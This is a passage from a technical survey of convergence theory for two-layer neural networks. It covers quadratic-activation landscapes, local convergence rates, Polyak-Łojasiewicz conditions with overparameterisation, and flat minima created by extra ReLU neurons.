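2. If neither group spans, the positive neurons are linearly dependent, because there are at least d of them. Some numbers aᵢ, not all zero, therefore satisfy Σᵢ vᵢaᵢwᵢ = 0. Move each positive neuron by εaᵢb, for any vector b. The first-order changes in Q cancel, which leaves Q + ε²c bbᵀ with c = Σᵢ vᵢaᵢ² > 0. The loss changes by ε²c bᵀGb to leading order, so without negative curvature bᵀGb ≥ 0 for every b. The negative neurons give bᵀGb ≤ 0 in the same way. Hence G = 0.

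The theorem implies that gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum if the steps are small enough and the weights stay bounded, but it gives no rate. A global minimum may not have zero loss. For almost every set of inputs, the minimum loss is zero when d ≤ n ≤ d(d+1)/2, whatever the labels. The upper limit is the number of free entries in a symmetric d × d matrix. When d = 10, this limit is 55, so a student with 20 neurons and 200 hidden weights generally can't fit 100 arbitrary labels. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they remark that having more weights than samples is enough for a perfect fit.

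When a quadratic teacher with positive output weights generates the labels, the student can be narrower. Theorem 2.2 requires only d neurons, all with positive output weights. This student has no negative neurons to force bᵀGb ≤ 0, so the proof uses the teacher's positive weights instead. The training loss equals ½⟨Q − Q⋆, G⟩, where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of products of corresponding entries. At a critical point ⟨Q, G⟩ = 0, so the loss is −½⟨Q⋆, G⟩. This can't be positive when neither G nor Q⋆ has negative eigenvalues, so the loss is zero.

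The theorem also assumes that d ≤ n ≤ cd² for some constant c, but this argument doesn't need that restriction. With at least d(d+1)/2 samples in general position, zero loss implies Q = Q⋆, so the student computes the same function as the teacher.

A second part of Theorem 2.2 covers points that are only approximately local minima. It assumes Gaussian inputs, more than d neurons, equal output weights and a sample size between order d log d and order d². For output weights of 1, if the gradient norm is at most ε₁ and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −ε₂, the loss is at most

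ε₁ max(√(1 + 14 tr Q⋆), 4ε₁) + ½ε₂ tr Q⋆,

where tr Q⋆ is the sum of the squared lengths of the teacher's weight vectors when its output weights are 1. Several algorithms, including gradient descent with added random perturbations, find such points in polynomial time. The guarantee is much weaker than linear convergence, but it needs no special starting point.

### How much width is necessary?

A width of d is large when the inputs have many dimensions. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, give a condition on the width m that depends on the sample size n instead of d. The condition is m(m+1)/2 > n, or roughly m > √(2n), so 14 neurons are enough for 100 samples, even if the inputs have a thousand dimensions. The result holds for arbitrary data and any smooth convex loss, but it applies to a modified objective, which adds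 weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and a small random term ⟨C, UUᵀ⟩, where C is a random matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

The proof is by dimension counting. At a critical point, the columns of U all lie in the null space of a matrix S + λI + C, where λ here denotes the weight decay strength and S is a weighted sum of the n matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. If U had full rank m, this null space would have at least m dimensions, which imposes m(m+1)/2 conditions on a symmetric matrix. S has only n adjustable coefficients, so if m(m+1)/2 > n and C is random, the conditions cannot be met, with probability 1. The columns of U must therefore be linearly dependent, and an argument like case 2 above shows that such a critical point is a global minimum if it has no negative curvature.

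Du and Lee also prove that the random term is unnecessary when m ≥ d. In their analysis, weight decay has the second benefit of limiting the size of the weights, which bounds the gap between test and training loss. For Gaussian inputs, a loss with bounded slope, and weights with Frobenius norm at most M, this gap is at most of order M²√(d/n). The number of neurons does not appear in this bound.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks much narrower than the theorems require often suffice for data from a teacher. They drew ten random teachers for each network size, ran gradient descent from ten random starts per teacher, and counted a teacher as a success only if all ten runs reached a global minimum. With 100 samples and 20 inputs, the fitted success probability crossed one half at 5.5 neurons, or 110 hidden weights. With five neurons and a varying number of inputs,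 it crossed one half at 25.4 inputs, or 127 hidden weights. (The figure's caption gives different fixed sizes, 10 inputs and 10 neurons, but the sizes in the text fit the paper's claim that success begins once the weights outnumber the samples.) In the first experiment, the theorems would require 20 or 40 neurons, and Du and Lee's condition would require 14.

In another run, with 20 inputs and 100 samples whose labels were random numbers, gradient descent reached zero training error once the student was wide enough. The paper describes all the output weights as equal to 1, but a sum of squares can't produce the negative labels, so the run must have used weights of both signs.

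### Curvature returns across the rotations

The global results say little about speed, and most of them require very wide students. At matched width the local theory is more precise. It needs the average of (xᵀHx)xxᵀ over Gaussian inputs, for a symmetric matrix H. Away from the diagonal, the entry in row a and column b is the average of xₐx_b xᵀHx. Only the two terms of xᵀHx that contain xₐx_b contribute, and they give 2Hₐb. On the diagonal, E[xₐ⁴] = 3 and E[xₐ²xⱼ²] = 1 for j ≠ a, so the entry is 3Hₐₐ plus the other diagonal entries of H. Together,

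E[(xᵀHx)xxᵀ] = 2H + tr(H)I,

and therefore

E[(xᵀHx)²] = 2‖H‖_F² + tr(H)².

If the student's weights move from W⋆ in the direction Δ, a d × k matrix, the first-order change in Q is H = W⋆Δᵀ + ΔW⋆ᵀ. The curvature of the population loss in that direction is 2‖H‖_F² + tr(H)². It vanishes only when H = 0, which happens exactly when Δ is an infinitesimal rotation, meaning Δ = W⋆Ω for an antisymmetric matrix Ω.

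Directions perpendicular to all the rotations are those for which W⋆ᵀΔ is symmetric. For them,

‖H‖_F² = 2‖ΔW⋆ᵀ‖_F² + 2‖W⋆ᵀΔ‖_F² ≥ 2σₖ²‖Δ‖_F²,

where σₖ is again the smallest singular value of W⋆. The curvature across the set of solutions is therefore at least 4σₖ². When d > k this value is exact, because moving the weakest direction of W⋆ out of the teacher's subspace attains it. The largest eigenvalue is at most 8σ₁² + 4‖W⋆‖_F².

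Neither bound contains the condition number λ from the curvature theorem. For twenty neurons with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, the curvature bound for other activations divides by κ²λ, which is about 8,700. For the quadratic activation, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 4 and the largest is at most about 219, so their ratio is at most about 55. The quadratic network is better conditioned because training only has to recover Q⋆ and doesn't have to separate nearly parallel neurons, which makes the problem hard for other activations.

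Gradient descent also makes no first-order movement along the flat directions. The gradient with respect to U is 2GU, and Uᵀ(2GU) is symmetric, so the gradient is perpendicular to every infinitesimal rotation of U. *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks*, by Pengcheng Cheng, develops this geometry in detail. It measures the distance from U to the solutions as

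dist(U, W⋆) = min over R of ‖U − W⋆R‖_F,

the distance to the nearest rotated copy of the teacher. Near the teacher, the loss satisfies one-point strong convexity towards that nearest copy, and the usual contraction argument applies. After each step the nearest copy may change, but the new nearest copy is by definition no farther away than the old one.

### A start from second moments

For most activations, tensor initialisation needs a third-order moment because a matrix can't identify the individual neurons. Here a matrix is enough. Consider the average

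M = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢxᵢᵀ − I).

This is half the sample estimate of the second moment M₂ from the tensor method, and its expectation is Q⋆ by the Gaussian formula with H = Q⋆. The spectral start takes the k largest eigenvalues of M and their eigenvectors. These eigenvalues are positive when the sample is large enough. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the columns of U₀.

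Two quadratic networks with the same second moment compute the same function, so the ambiguity that makes matrix methods fail for other activations has no effect here.

### How fast is the local convergence?

White, Sanghavi and Ward (2015) gave an early proof for finite samples in *The local convexity of solving systems of quadratic equations*. They show that a sample size of order dk log² d gives positive curvature along the line from U to its nearest solution whenever dist(U, W⋆) is below 0.3σₖ²/‖W⋆‖_F. (All orders in this paragraph treat the teacher's conditioning as fixed.) Their spectral initialisation lands in this region with order dk⁶ log² d samples. Gradient descent then converges linearly, using the same training set throughout. But their upper bound on the curvature grows like d², which forces a step size of order 1/d⁴, and with 100 inputs this dependence alone multiplies the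 number of steps by 100 million.

The upper bound is so large because it allows for the worst point in the region. A Gaussian input has squared length about d. If the student's error happens to line up with one of the training inputs, that single sample can contribute a very large curvature. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids such points by itself. They restrict attention to weights that satisfy two conditions, after the best rotation:

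- the distance to the teacher is at most σₖ²/(24‖W⋆‖_F);
- for every training input x, the length of (U − W⋆)ᵀx is at most √(log d) · σₖ²/(24‖W⋆‖_F).

Inside this region, the largest curvature is at most of order σₖ² log d + ‖W⋆‖_F². For the squared loss with the factor ½, the lower bound on curvature is about 2.05σₖ² in the relevant directions, roughly half the exact population value at the teacher. The region's radius also has an explicit constant, and for five perpendicular neurons of length one it is 1/120 of the size of W⋆.

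The second condition is hard to verify because the iterates depend on every training input. Li and colleagues handle this with a leave-one-out argument. For each sample, they consider a second run of gradient descent, used only in the proof, that omits that sample. This run is independent of the omitted input, so its error is unlikely to align closely with that input. Since one sample out of n has little influence, the real run stays close to the second one, and its error is also unlikely to align closely with the input.

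Their Theorem 1 requires of order dk⁴ log d samples. The distance to the nearest solution then shrinks by a factor 1 − ½ησₖ² at every step, with a step size η of order 1/((k + log d)²σₖ²), again for fixed conditioning. Reaching a relative error of ε takes of order k² log(1/ε) steps, up to logarithms of d. Most of the samples are needed to find a starting point in the region, since of order dk³ log d samples are enough once the weights are there.

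Cheng's paper gives a more elementary proof with a much larger sample requirement, of order

(k²d⁸/δ) · (‖Q⋆‖_F/σₖ²)²,

where δ is the permitted failure probability. For ten inputs, two perpendicular neurons of length one and δ = 0.05, the full condition asks for about 8 × 10¹⁵ samples. In the paper's own experiments, a few hundred were enough for recovery.

The power d⁸ has two sources. The proof contributes d⁴ by bounding the sampling error over all symmetric matrices at once, using only its variance. The other d⁴ arises because the proven neighbourhood has radius σₖ/(4(d+3)), and entering it requires estimating Q⋆ to an accuracy of order 1/d². Inside the neighbourhood, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps) reduces the distance at least as fast as e^(−σₖ²t/2). For gradient descent, the proof gives a step count of order d² because it bounds tr(H)² by d‖H‖_F².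 Along the directions in which a k-neuron student can move, the largest population curvature at the teacher doesn't grow with d, so this factor is also an artefact of the proof.

The table compares the three guarantees for teachers with fixed conditioning, leaving out logarithms of d and constants.

| | Samples | Steps to reach relative error ε |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | dk⁶ | d⁴k² log(1/ε) |
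| Li and colleagues | dk⁴ | k² log(1/ε) |
| Cheng | d⁸k³/δ | d² log(1/ε) |

A rank-k matrix Q⋆ has only dk − k(k−1)/2 free parameters, so even a sample size of order dk⁴ leaves room for improvement. Li and colleagues note that convex optimisation over d × d matrices succeeds with order dk measurements but takes much more computation. *Non-convex matrix sensing* (2024) proves that gradient descent with a spectral start also needs only a number of samples linear in the rank to recover a matrix from Gaussian measurements. A quadratic network poses a closely related problem, but its measurements have the special form xxᵀ.

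### Random starts and large widths

Xia and Shi (2019), in *Learning One-hidden-layer neural networks via Provable Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, aim to remove the need for spectral initialization. By their theorem, gradient descent from random Gaussian weights enters the good region within order k log d steps and then converges linearly. The stated sample size is of order dk² times a high power of a logarithm.

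The proof doesn't establish this for more than one neuron. It assumes "without loss of generality" that all teacher neurons equal the first coordinate vector, citing the rotational symmetry of Gaussian inputs. Rotating the inputs can align one neuron with that vector, but it can't make different neurons identical. For k ≥ 2 identical neurons, σₖ is zero, so the region in the theorem has radius zero and the stated rate gives no contraction.

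The experiments support the two-stage picture. With ten neurons, 20 to 80 inputs, and 1,000 samples per input dimension, the error stayed almost constant for a few hundred steps, then fell geometrically.

A small random start can also work when the student is much wider than the teacher. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) let U be a full d × d matrix and approximately recover a rank-k target from order dk² measurements, up to logarithmic factors. The small start keeps the surplus neurons from fitting spurious patterns, but the surplus rank slows the final convergence.

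Cheng proves a related bias towards simple solutions when the data don't determine Q. If all measurement matrices share eigenvectors, gradient flow started from a very small multiple of the identity approaches the matrices with the smallest trace among those that fit the data. The matrices xxᵀ of a Gaussian sample don't share eigenvectors, so this result doesn't apply directly to the networks here.

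Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, study teachers and students whose widths are both proportional to d. The matrix Q⋆ then has on the order of d² unknowns, so they let the sample size grow like d². With weight decay, they find a critical student width that is smaller than d. Above this width, gradient flow reaches the best fit among all matrices without negative eigenvalues, just as it would with d or more neurons. Below it, the flow gets stuck at a higher loss. As the weight decay tends to zero, they obtain an exact formula, in terms of the two widths, for the sample size at which the student recovers the teacher perfectly. For training without weight decay, they only conjecture such a formula.

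These predictions rest partly on methods from statistical physics rather than complete proofs. Martin and colleagues replace the measurements xxᵀ with Gaussian matrices that have the same covariance, and make simplifying assumptions about the long-time dynamics. Their simulations agree with the predictions. If the predictions are right, the width of d in the global theorems is sufficient but not necessary for typical Gaussian data, as the small experiments of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had suggested.

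## What replaces strong convexity when weights outnumber samples?

In quadratic networks, the flat directions come from a symmetry. When the hidden layer has more weights than there are training samples, every activation produces flat directions, because n labels cannot determine more than n weights. The training loss can still fall exponentially fast if small changes to the weights can correct any pattern of errors on the samples.

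### Why strict curvature is impossible

Let Fᵢ(W) be the student's output on sample i and rᵢ = Fᵢ(W) − yᵢ its error there. The empirical loss is then ‖r‖²/(2n), where r is the vector of all n errors. The Jacobian J is the md × n matrix whose i-th column contains the derivatives of Fᵢ with respect to the hidden weights. The part of this column that belongs to neuron j is vⱼφ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ. Differentiating the loss twice gives

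∇²fₙ(W) = (1/n) JJᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²Fᵢ(W).

At zero training error, the Hessian's second term vanishes, leaving JJᵀ/n. J has n columns, so the Hessian has rank at most n. With d = k = m = 100 and n = 1,000, at least 9,000 of its 10,000 eigenvalues are zero.

The loss is usually not even convex near such a point. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, by Liu, Zhu and Belkin, proves this when ∇²Fᵢ has rank above 2n for at least one sample. In a one-hidden-layer network with fixed output weights, each neuron contributes at most 1 to that rank, so the condition requires more than 2n neurons, or over 2,000 in the example.

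A simpler argument also covers the example when the activation is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is strictly convex. If the output weights are positive and the inputs span all d dimensions, the sum of the n outputs is a strictly convex function of W. Suppose that two different weight matrices, W and W′, both fit every label. At their midpoint the outputs sum to less than the labels do, so the loss is positive, but convexity would require it to be zero. If J has rank n at a perfect fit, there are other perfect fits arbitrarily close to it, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of that fit.

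### The Jacobian argument

The gradient of the loss is Jr/n. Its squared length therefore satisfies

‖∇fₙ(W)‖² = rᵀJᵀJr/n² ≥ σ_min²(J)‖r‖²/n² = (2σ_min²(J)/n) fₙ(W),

where σ_min(J) is the smallest of the n singular values of J. This is the PL condition with μ = σ_min²(J)/n. If σ_min(J) stays above some s > 0 along the path of gradient descent and the curvature stays below M₀, a step of size 1/M₀ multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − s²/(nM₀).

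The n × n matrix JᵀJ, known as the tangent kernel, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the md × md matrix JJᵀ. Unless n = md, only the smaller of the two can be positive definite. With more samples than weights, JJᵀ can be positive definite, which gives strong convexity at the teacher. When weights outnumber samples, only JᵀJ can be positive definite, and this gives the PL condition instead.

Networks of this kind cannot rely on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition everywhere. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) explain in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* that the condition makes every point with zero gradient a global minimum, which is not true of standard training losses. They also cite a result by Rebjock and Boumal that, for twice continuously differentiable functions, PL near a minimum is equivalent to the loss growing at least quadratically with distance from the set of solutions. PL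 therefore requires curvature across the solution set but not along it.

A convergence proof therefore has to bound σ_min(J) from below in some region and show that gradient descent never leaves that region.

### The local theorem

Theorem 2.5 of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues does both for a student with the same width as the teacher. Let σ_max and σ_min be the largest and smallest singular values of the teacher's weight matrix W⋆. The theorem assumes the following.

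- **Data.** The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the labels are the teacher's exact outputs.
- **Activation.** φ has bounded first and second derivatives. For a standard normal number g, the average slope E[φ′(σg)] is either non-zero for every σ > 0 or zero for every σ. The average second derivative E[φ″(σg)] is non-zero for every σ, as it is for softplus.
- **Teacher.** The sizes of the output weights and the lengths of the hidden weight vectors lie between fixed positive constants.
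- **Width and sample size.** k ≥ d and d ≤ n ≤ c₀(σ_min⁴/σ_max⁸)d², for a small constant c₀.
- **Starting point.** The initial hidden weights satisfy ‖W₀ − W⋆‖_F ≤ C₀(σ_min³/σ_max) · d^(5/2)/(n^(3/2)k). Each initial output weight is within C₀(σ_min³/σ_max) · d^(5/2)/(n^(3/2)k^(3/2)) of the teacher's.

Gradient descent then trains both layers on the same n samples throughout. If the step size α is at most 1/β, where β = C(σ_max² + 1)k, the training loss after T steps is at most

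(1 − cαd/n)^T

times its initial value. This holds with probability at least 1 − 1/n − 2n e^(−b√d). The letters b, c, C and C₀ stand for positive constants that do not depend on d, k or n.

The theorem also covers the sigmoid, tanh and the error function, whose average second derivative is always zero. For these, 1 replaces σ_min in the conditions. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, because its derivative jumps at zero, or the quadratic activation and the squared ReLU, because their slopes are unbounded. The quadratic activation has its own global landscape theorems.

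Suppose the 100 teacher neurons in the earlier example are orthogonal unit vectors, so σ_max = σ_min = 1. The permitted starting distance is then about 0.03C₀, or 0.3% of the size of W⋆ if C₀ is 1. With the largest allowed step, reducing the loss by a constant factor takes on the order of nk/d = 1,000 steps. The last line of the proof drops a factor of d. Keeping that factor gives a faster rate, 1 − c′ασ_min²d²/n, which requires only on the order of ten steps.

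Adding neurons does not make the conditions easier to meet. If all k teacher vectors have length one, σ_max² is at least k/d, so the upper limit on n is at most c₀d⁴/k². Since n must also be at least d, the theorem cannot apply once k exceeds roughly d^(3/2).

### How Gaussian inputs control the Jacobian

The proof has to show that the n columns of J are far from linearly dependent. Random vectors have this property when the space is large enough. If n independent vectors with mean zero and length about d are spread evenly over d² dimensions, the inner product of two of them is typically of order d, while each has squared length about d². Their matrix of inner products is therefore d²I plus noise of norm about d√n. This noise is too small to make the matrix singular if n is below a small constant times d², which explains the upper limit on the sample size.

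The columns of J have nonzero mean, so their inner products are much larger than this. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues remove the mean in three steps.

1. **Centre the slopes.** They subtract the average of φ′(wᵢ⋆·x) from each neuron's slope. With high probability, the smallest singular value of the original J is at least that of the centred matrix.
2. **Standardise the remaining mean.** For Gaussian x, the average of φ′(w·x)x is w times the average second derivative. Arranged as a k × d table, the mean of each centred column is thus W⋆ with its rows rescaled. Multiplying by a left inverse of this table turns the mean into the d × d identity matrix. A left inverse exists only if the table has rank d, and this is where the proof uses k ≥ d.
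3. **Delete the diagonal.** Only the d diagonal entries of the identity are non-zero. Deleting the corresponding rows cannot increase the smallest singular value, and the other d² − d rows have mean zero.

The remaining columns are independent, have length of order d and rarely deviate far from their typical behaviour. Therefore σ_min(J) ≥ cσ_min d at the teacher's weights, which gives a PL constant of order σ_min²d²/n. For the sigmoid and tanh, the last two steps are unnecessary because the centred columns already have mean zero.

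### Why the weights stay near the start

Because φ″ is bounded, moving the hidden weights from the teacher's W⋆ to W changes the Jacobian by at most a constant times √(nd) · ‖W − W⋆‖_F. A similar bound holds for the output weights. Within a radius R of order σ_min√(d/n), σ_min(J) is therefore at least half its value at the teacher. The PL inequality still holds when the output layer is also trained, because that layer's gradient only adds to the left-hand side.

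The proof can reuse the same data at every step, whereas Zhong and colleagues need a fresh batch each time. Reuse works because the random-matrix argument concerns only W⋆, which does not depend on the samples, and the bound on the change in J holds for all nearby weights at once. That bound requires only that the inputs have typical sizes.

It remains to show that gradient descent stays within the radius R. The squared gradient norm is at most m_U times the loss, where m_U is of order σ_max²k, and at least m_L times the loss, where m_L is of order σ_min²d²/n. As long as the weights are inside the region, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor per step, so the lengths of the steps shrink geometrically too. Their sum is at most

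(4/m_L) √(m_U · initial loss).

If the weights start close enough to the teacher, the initial loss is low enough to keep this total below R. Each step therefore ends inside the region, which guarantees the same decrease at the next step. The starting distance must be smaller than R to leave room for the weights to move.

Starting close to the teacher matters in this argument only because it makes the initial loss small and the Jacobian well conditioned. The argument would also hold for any other starting point with both properties, even if the labels did not come from a teacher.

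### Zero training error is not recovery of the teacher

The theorem bounds only the training loss, although Soltanolkotabi and colleagues write that gradient descent "converges to the planted model", meaning the teacher. When J has rank n, the weights near W⋆ that fit the training data perfectly form a surface of dimension md − n, and gradient descent can end anywhere on it.

To first order, training may correct only a small part of the initial error. The gradient Jr/n lies in the n-dimensional space that the columns of J span. If J barely changes during training, the part of W₀ − W⋆ perpendicular to that space stays as it was. When the initial error points in a random direction, this part accounts on average for a fraction 1 − n/(md) of the squared distance between W₀ and W⋆. In the example with 10,000 hidden weights and 1,000 samples, the fraction is 90%, so training can reach zero loss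 while the distance to the teacher falls by only about 5%.

The theorem also gives no method for finding its starting point, and tensor initialisation cannot provide one. Tensor initialisation needs linearly independent teacher vectors, so the two results overlap only at k = d. In that case, estimating the small tensor to accuracy ε takes of order d²/ε² samples, more than the c₀d² that the local theorem allows.

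### Experiments with softplus networks

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues started their experiments from random weights, so the experiments tested more than the theorem guarantees. They used a sharpened softplus, (1/10) log(1 + e^(10z)), with 100 samples and teacher output weights of 1. The number of runs and the criterion for success were the same as in their quadratic experiments.

| Fixed size | Even odds of success | Hidden weights at that point | All runs succeed from |
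|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs | 11.4 neurons | 114 | 13 neurons |
| 10 neurons | 10.7 inputs | 107 | 12 inputs |

The even-odds points come from a logistic curve fitted to the success rates. In both cases, success becomes likely once the number of hidden weights slightly exceeds the number of samples. With 10 inputs, n equals d², which is probably already too many samples for the theorem, since c₀ has to be small.

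They also trained softplus networks on independent random labels, with 10 inputs and 100 samples. Gradient descent reached zero training error once the hidden layer had more than about 150 weights, or 1.5 per sample. As in the quadratic run with random labels, the output weights must have had both signs, although the paper says they were all 1. No teacher network generated these labels, so zero training error alone is not evidence that training has recovered a teacher.

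### Dropping the teacher

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved that a sufficiently wide network can fit arbitrary labels from a random start. They train only the hidden layer. Half of the output weights are positive and half negative, all of the same fixed size. For softplus neurons and n inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with d ≤ n ≤ cd², their Corollary 2.2 requires

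√(md) ≥ Cn.

With high probability, the length of the error vector after T steps is then at most 3(1 − c₁d/n)^T times the length of the label vector. Reaching a relative error of ε takes on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) steps.

Width helps here because it keeps the Jacobian almost constant. The initial weights have total length about √(md), and gradient descent moves them by at most a constant times √n. With 1,000 samples and a million hidden weights, the initial length is about 1,000 and the movement is at most about 32, ignoring the constant. Each neuron moves only slightly, so its slopes φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) hardly change. Other researchers call this the lazy regime. Its drawback is that the network behaves almost like a linear model with features fixed at random, so it learns little about which directions of the input matter.

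For ReLU neurons, the requirement rises to √(md) ≥ Cn²/d. With d = 100, n = 1,000 and C = 1 for both activations, softplus needs 10,000 neurons and ReLU needs a million, although ten neurons would give as many hidden weights as samples. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi report that a constant multiple of n weights seems to be enough in practice, and leave closing the gap to future work.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin generalise this reasoning. Their version of PL, called PL*, replaces the minimum loss with zero and doesn't presuppose that a perfect fit exists. Their theorem applies to smooth networks with the loss ½‖r‖², where r is the error vector and r₀ is its initial value. If every singular value of J lies between √μ and L throughout a ball of radius 2L‖r₀‖/μ around the starting point, then the ball contains a perfect fit, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges linearly to one.

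They also show that PL* can hold for every possible set of labels only if the tangent kernel is positive definite. Matched-width networks with ample data are an exception only because the teacher's labels are special.

Their theorem applies to smooth networks of any depth, but it requires a much larger width than the order n²/d that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need. For one hidden layer, the required width grows like n times the eighth power of the ball's radius. If μ stays of order one and the labels have fixed size, the radius is at least of order √n, so the width must be at least of order n⁵.

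### Following PL along the path

Recent analyses track the ratio of the squared gradient norm to the loss along the training path, and no longer require a well-conditioned Jacobian throughout a fixed ball.

The simplest case is a linear network with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero but the loss is not, so PL cannot hold everywhere. At any other point the PL condition holds with constant a² + b², because

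½‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²) · ½(ab − 1)².

One step of gradient descent multiplies the difference a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which is close to 1 for small steps. If the two weights start with different magnitudes, this difference stays away from zero, and so does the PL constant, which is at least |a² − b²|.

Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, develop this idea for two-layer linear networks of finite width. They use "overparameterised" in a different sense, to mean that a product of two matrices represents what a single matrix could. They allow any loss that is smooth and strongly convex in that product, and choose a new step size at each iteration. Near a solution, the convergence rate is worse than the single-matrix problem's by at most a factor of one condition number, which depends on the initial weights. In earlier analyses,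 the factor was the square of that number. The result has no direct counterpart for non-linear neurons, but a similar conserved difference appears in ReLU networks.

In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) train both layers of a ReLU network by gradient flow. For each neuron, the squared output weight minus the squared length of the hidden weight vector stays constant. They start every output weight at least as large in absolute value as the length of its hidden vector, so no output weight can change sign.

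When the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) constant is positive as long as every sample activates at least one neuron. Random inputs are likely to be nearly perpendicular when their dimension d is at least a constant times n², where n is the number of samples. If a neuron is active on a sample and its output weight has the same sign as the label, gradient descent moves the neuron's input weights towards that sample while the network's output is still too small in magnitude. The other samples barely interfere, so at least one neuron stays active on it.

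Each neuron has about a one in four chance of starting in this state for a given sample. The chance that some sample has no such neuron is therefore at most n(3/4)^m, and 4 log(n/δ) neurons bring it below δ. For 100 suitable samples and δ = 0.05, 31 neurons are enough. The loss then converges to zero exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n, whether the initial weights are large or small.

The theorem allows logarithmic width only when there are very few samples, at most of order √d. With fewer samples than input dimensions, even linear regression could typically fit every label, so the theorem shows that training a ReLU network succeeds on an easy fitting problem, despite the non-convex loss. PyTorch's default initialisation rarely meets the theorem's condition on the output weights, and Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails without that condition.

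| | Activation | Labels | Start | Size condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | Smooth | Teacher | Near the teacher | m = k ≥ d, d ≤ n ≤ c₀d² for a well-conditioned teacher |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Softplus | Arbitrary | Random | d ≤ n ≤ cd², md at least of order n² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | Arbitrary | Random | d ≤ n ≤ cd², md at least of order n⁴/d² |
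| Dana and colleagues | ReLU | Bounded, not close to zero | Random, with large output weights | n at most of order √d, m at least of order log n |

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, measured the PL ratio during training on real images. They prove that PL holds in a region if the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at the start of training is larger than the most it can change within that region. They assume that gradient descent stays inside the region, which Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove by adding up the step lengths.

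The experiments show that this assumption can fail. In a network of width 1,024 trained on handwritten digits, a step size of 0.001 moved the weights by 1.87, and both the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and the PL ratio deteriorated. Halving the step size reduced the movement to 0.158 and restored both. In all three runs of a convolutional network trained on a subset of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the PL ratio stayed positive during the stable phase of training. These measurements use the final training loss as a stand-in for the lowest loss in the region, so they support the local analysis but do not verify the theorem's conditions.

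## What happens to the curvature when the student has extra neurons?

Extra neurons create flat directions in the population loss, so more data cannot remove them. In most of these directions the loss still rises, but more slowly than a quadratic, so one-point strong convexity and the PL condition also fail.

Safran and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks whose output weights all equal 1. The teacher has k ≤ d perpendicular weight vectors of length one, and the student has m > k neurons.

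### How isolated minima become a continuum

Two student neurons with weights αw⋆ and (1 − α)w⋆ can together replace a teacher neuron w⋆ for any α between 0 and 1, because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for α ≥ 0. Safran and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that every global minimum comes from splitting teacher neurons in this way. The student neurons fall into k groups, one for each teacher neuron. Each neuron in group i equals αⱼwᵢ⋆ for some share αⱼ ≥ 0, and the shares in each group add up to 1.

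At a global minimum, the student and teacher agree on every input, so a few well-chosen inputs are enough for the proof. We take the teacher's weight vectors to be the first k coordinate axes.

1. At the input (−1, 0, …, 0) the teacher outputs 0. A student neuron with a negative first weight would output a positive number, which no other neuron could cancel. So no first weight is negative.
2. At (1, 0, …, 0) the teacher outputs 1, so the first weights of the student neurons add up to 1.
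3. Suppose one neuron has a first weight a > 0 and a second weight b > 0. At (1, −a/b, 0, …, 0) the teacher outputs 1 and this neuron outputs 0. The other neurons output at most their first weights, which add up to only 1 − a, so the student's output is too small.

The same argument works for the other coordinates, so each student neuron lies along a single teacher direction.

When every student neuron is non-zero, the shares can vary in m − k independent ways. With one extra neuron, the minima therefore form line segments. These segments meet where a neuron shrinks to zero, because that neuron can then grow along any other teacher direction. Repeating these moves lets the neurons exchange places in any order, so the isolated solutions of the matched-width problem become parts of one connected set.

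*Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) also describes the global minima of wide ReLU students. At a global minimum, the student's neurons fall into at most k + 1 types, however many neurons it has. This agrees with Theorem 1 if neurons with zero weights count as a separate type.

Theorem 1 doesn't extend to all teacher vectors, although Safran and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to general ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the teacher's vectors sum to zero, a student with the vectors −wᵢ⋆ computes the same function, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. The three neurons at 120 degrees to each other are an example. Zhou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the absolute value as the activation, so at zero loss every student neuron lies along the line of some teacher neuron.

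Splitting also turns a non-global minimum into a critical point of the wider network. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this point is still a local minimum for some splitting coefficients.

### Counting the flat directions

At zero loss, the curvature in a direction u = (u₁, …, uₘ) is the mean square of the first-order change in the student's output. Neurons in the same group are active on the same inputs, so this change depends only on the sum of their movements. If the movements in every group add up to zero, the curvature is zero. Otherwise it is positive and equals the curvature of the matched-width network when each neuron moves by its group's sum. The Hessian therefore has rank kd and (m − k)d zero eigenvalues.

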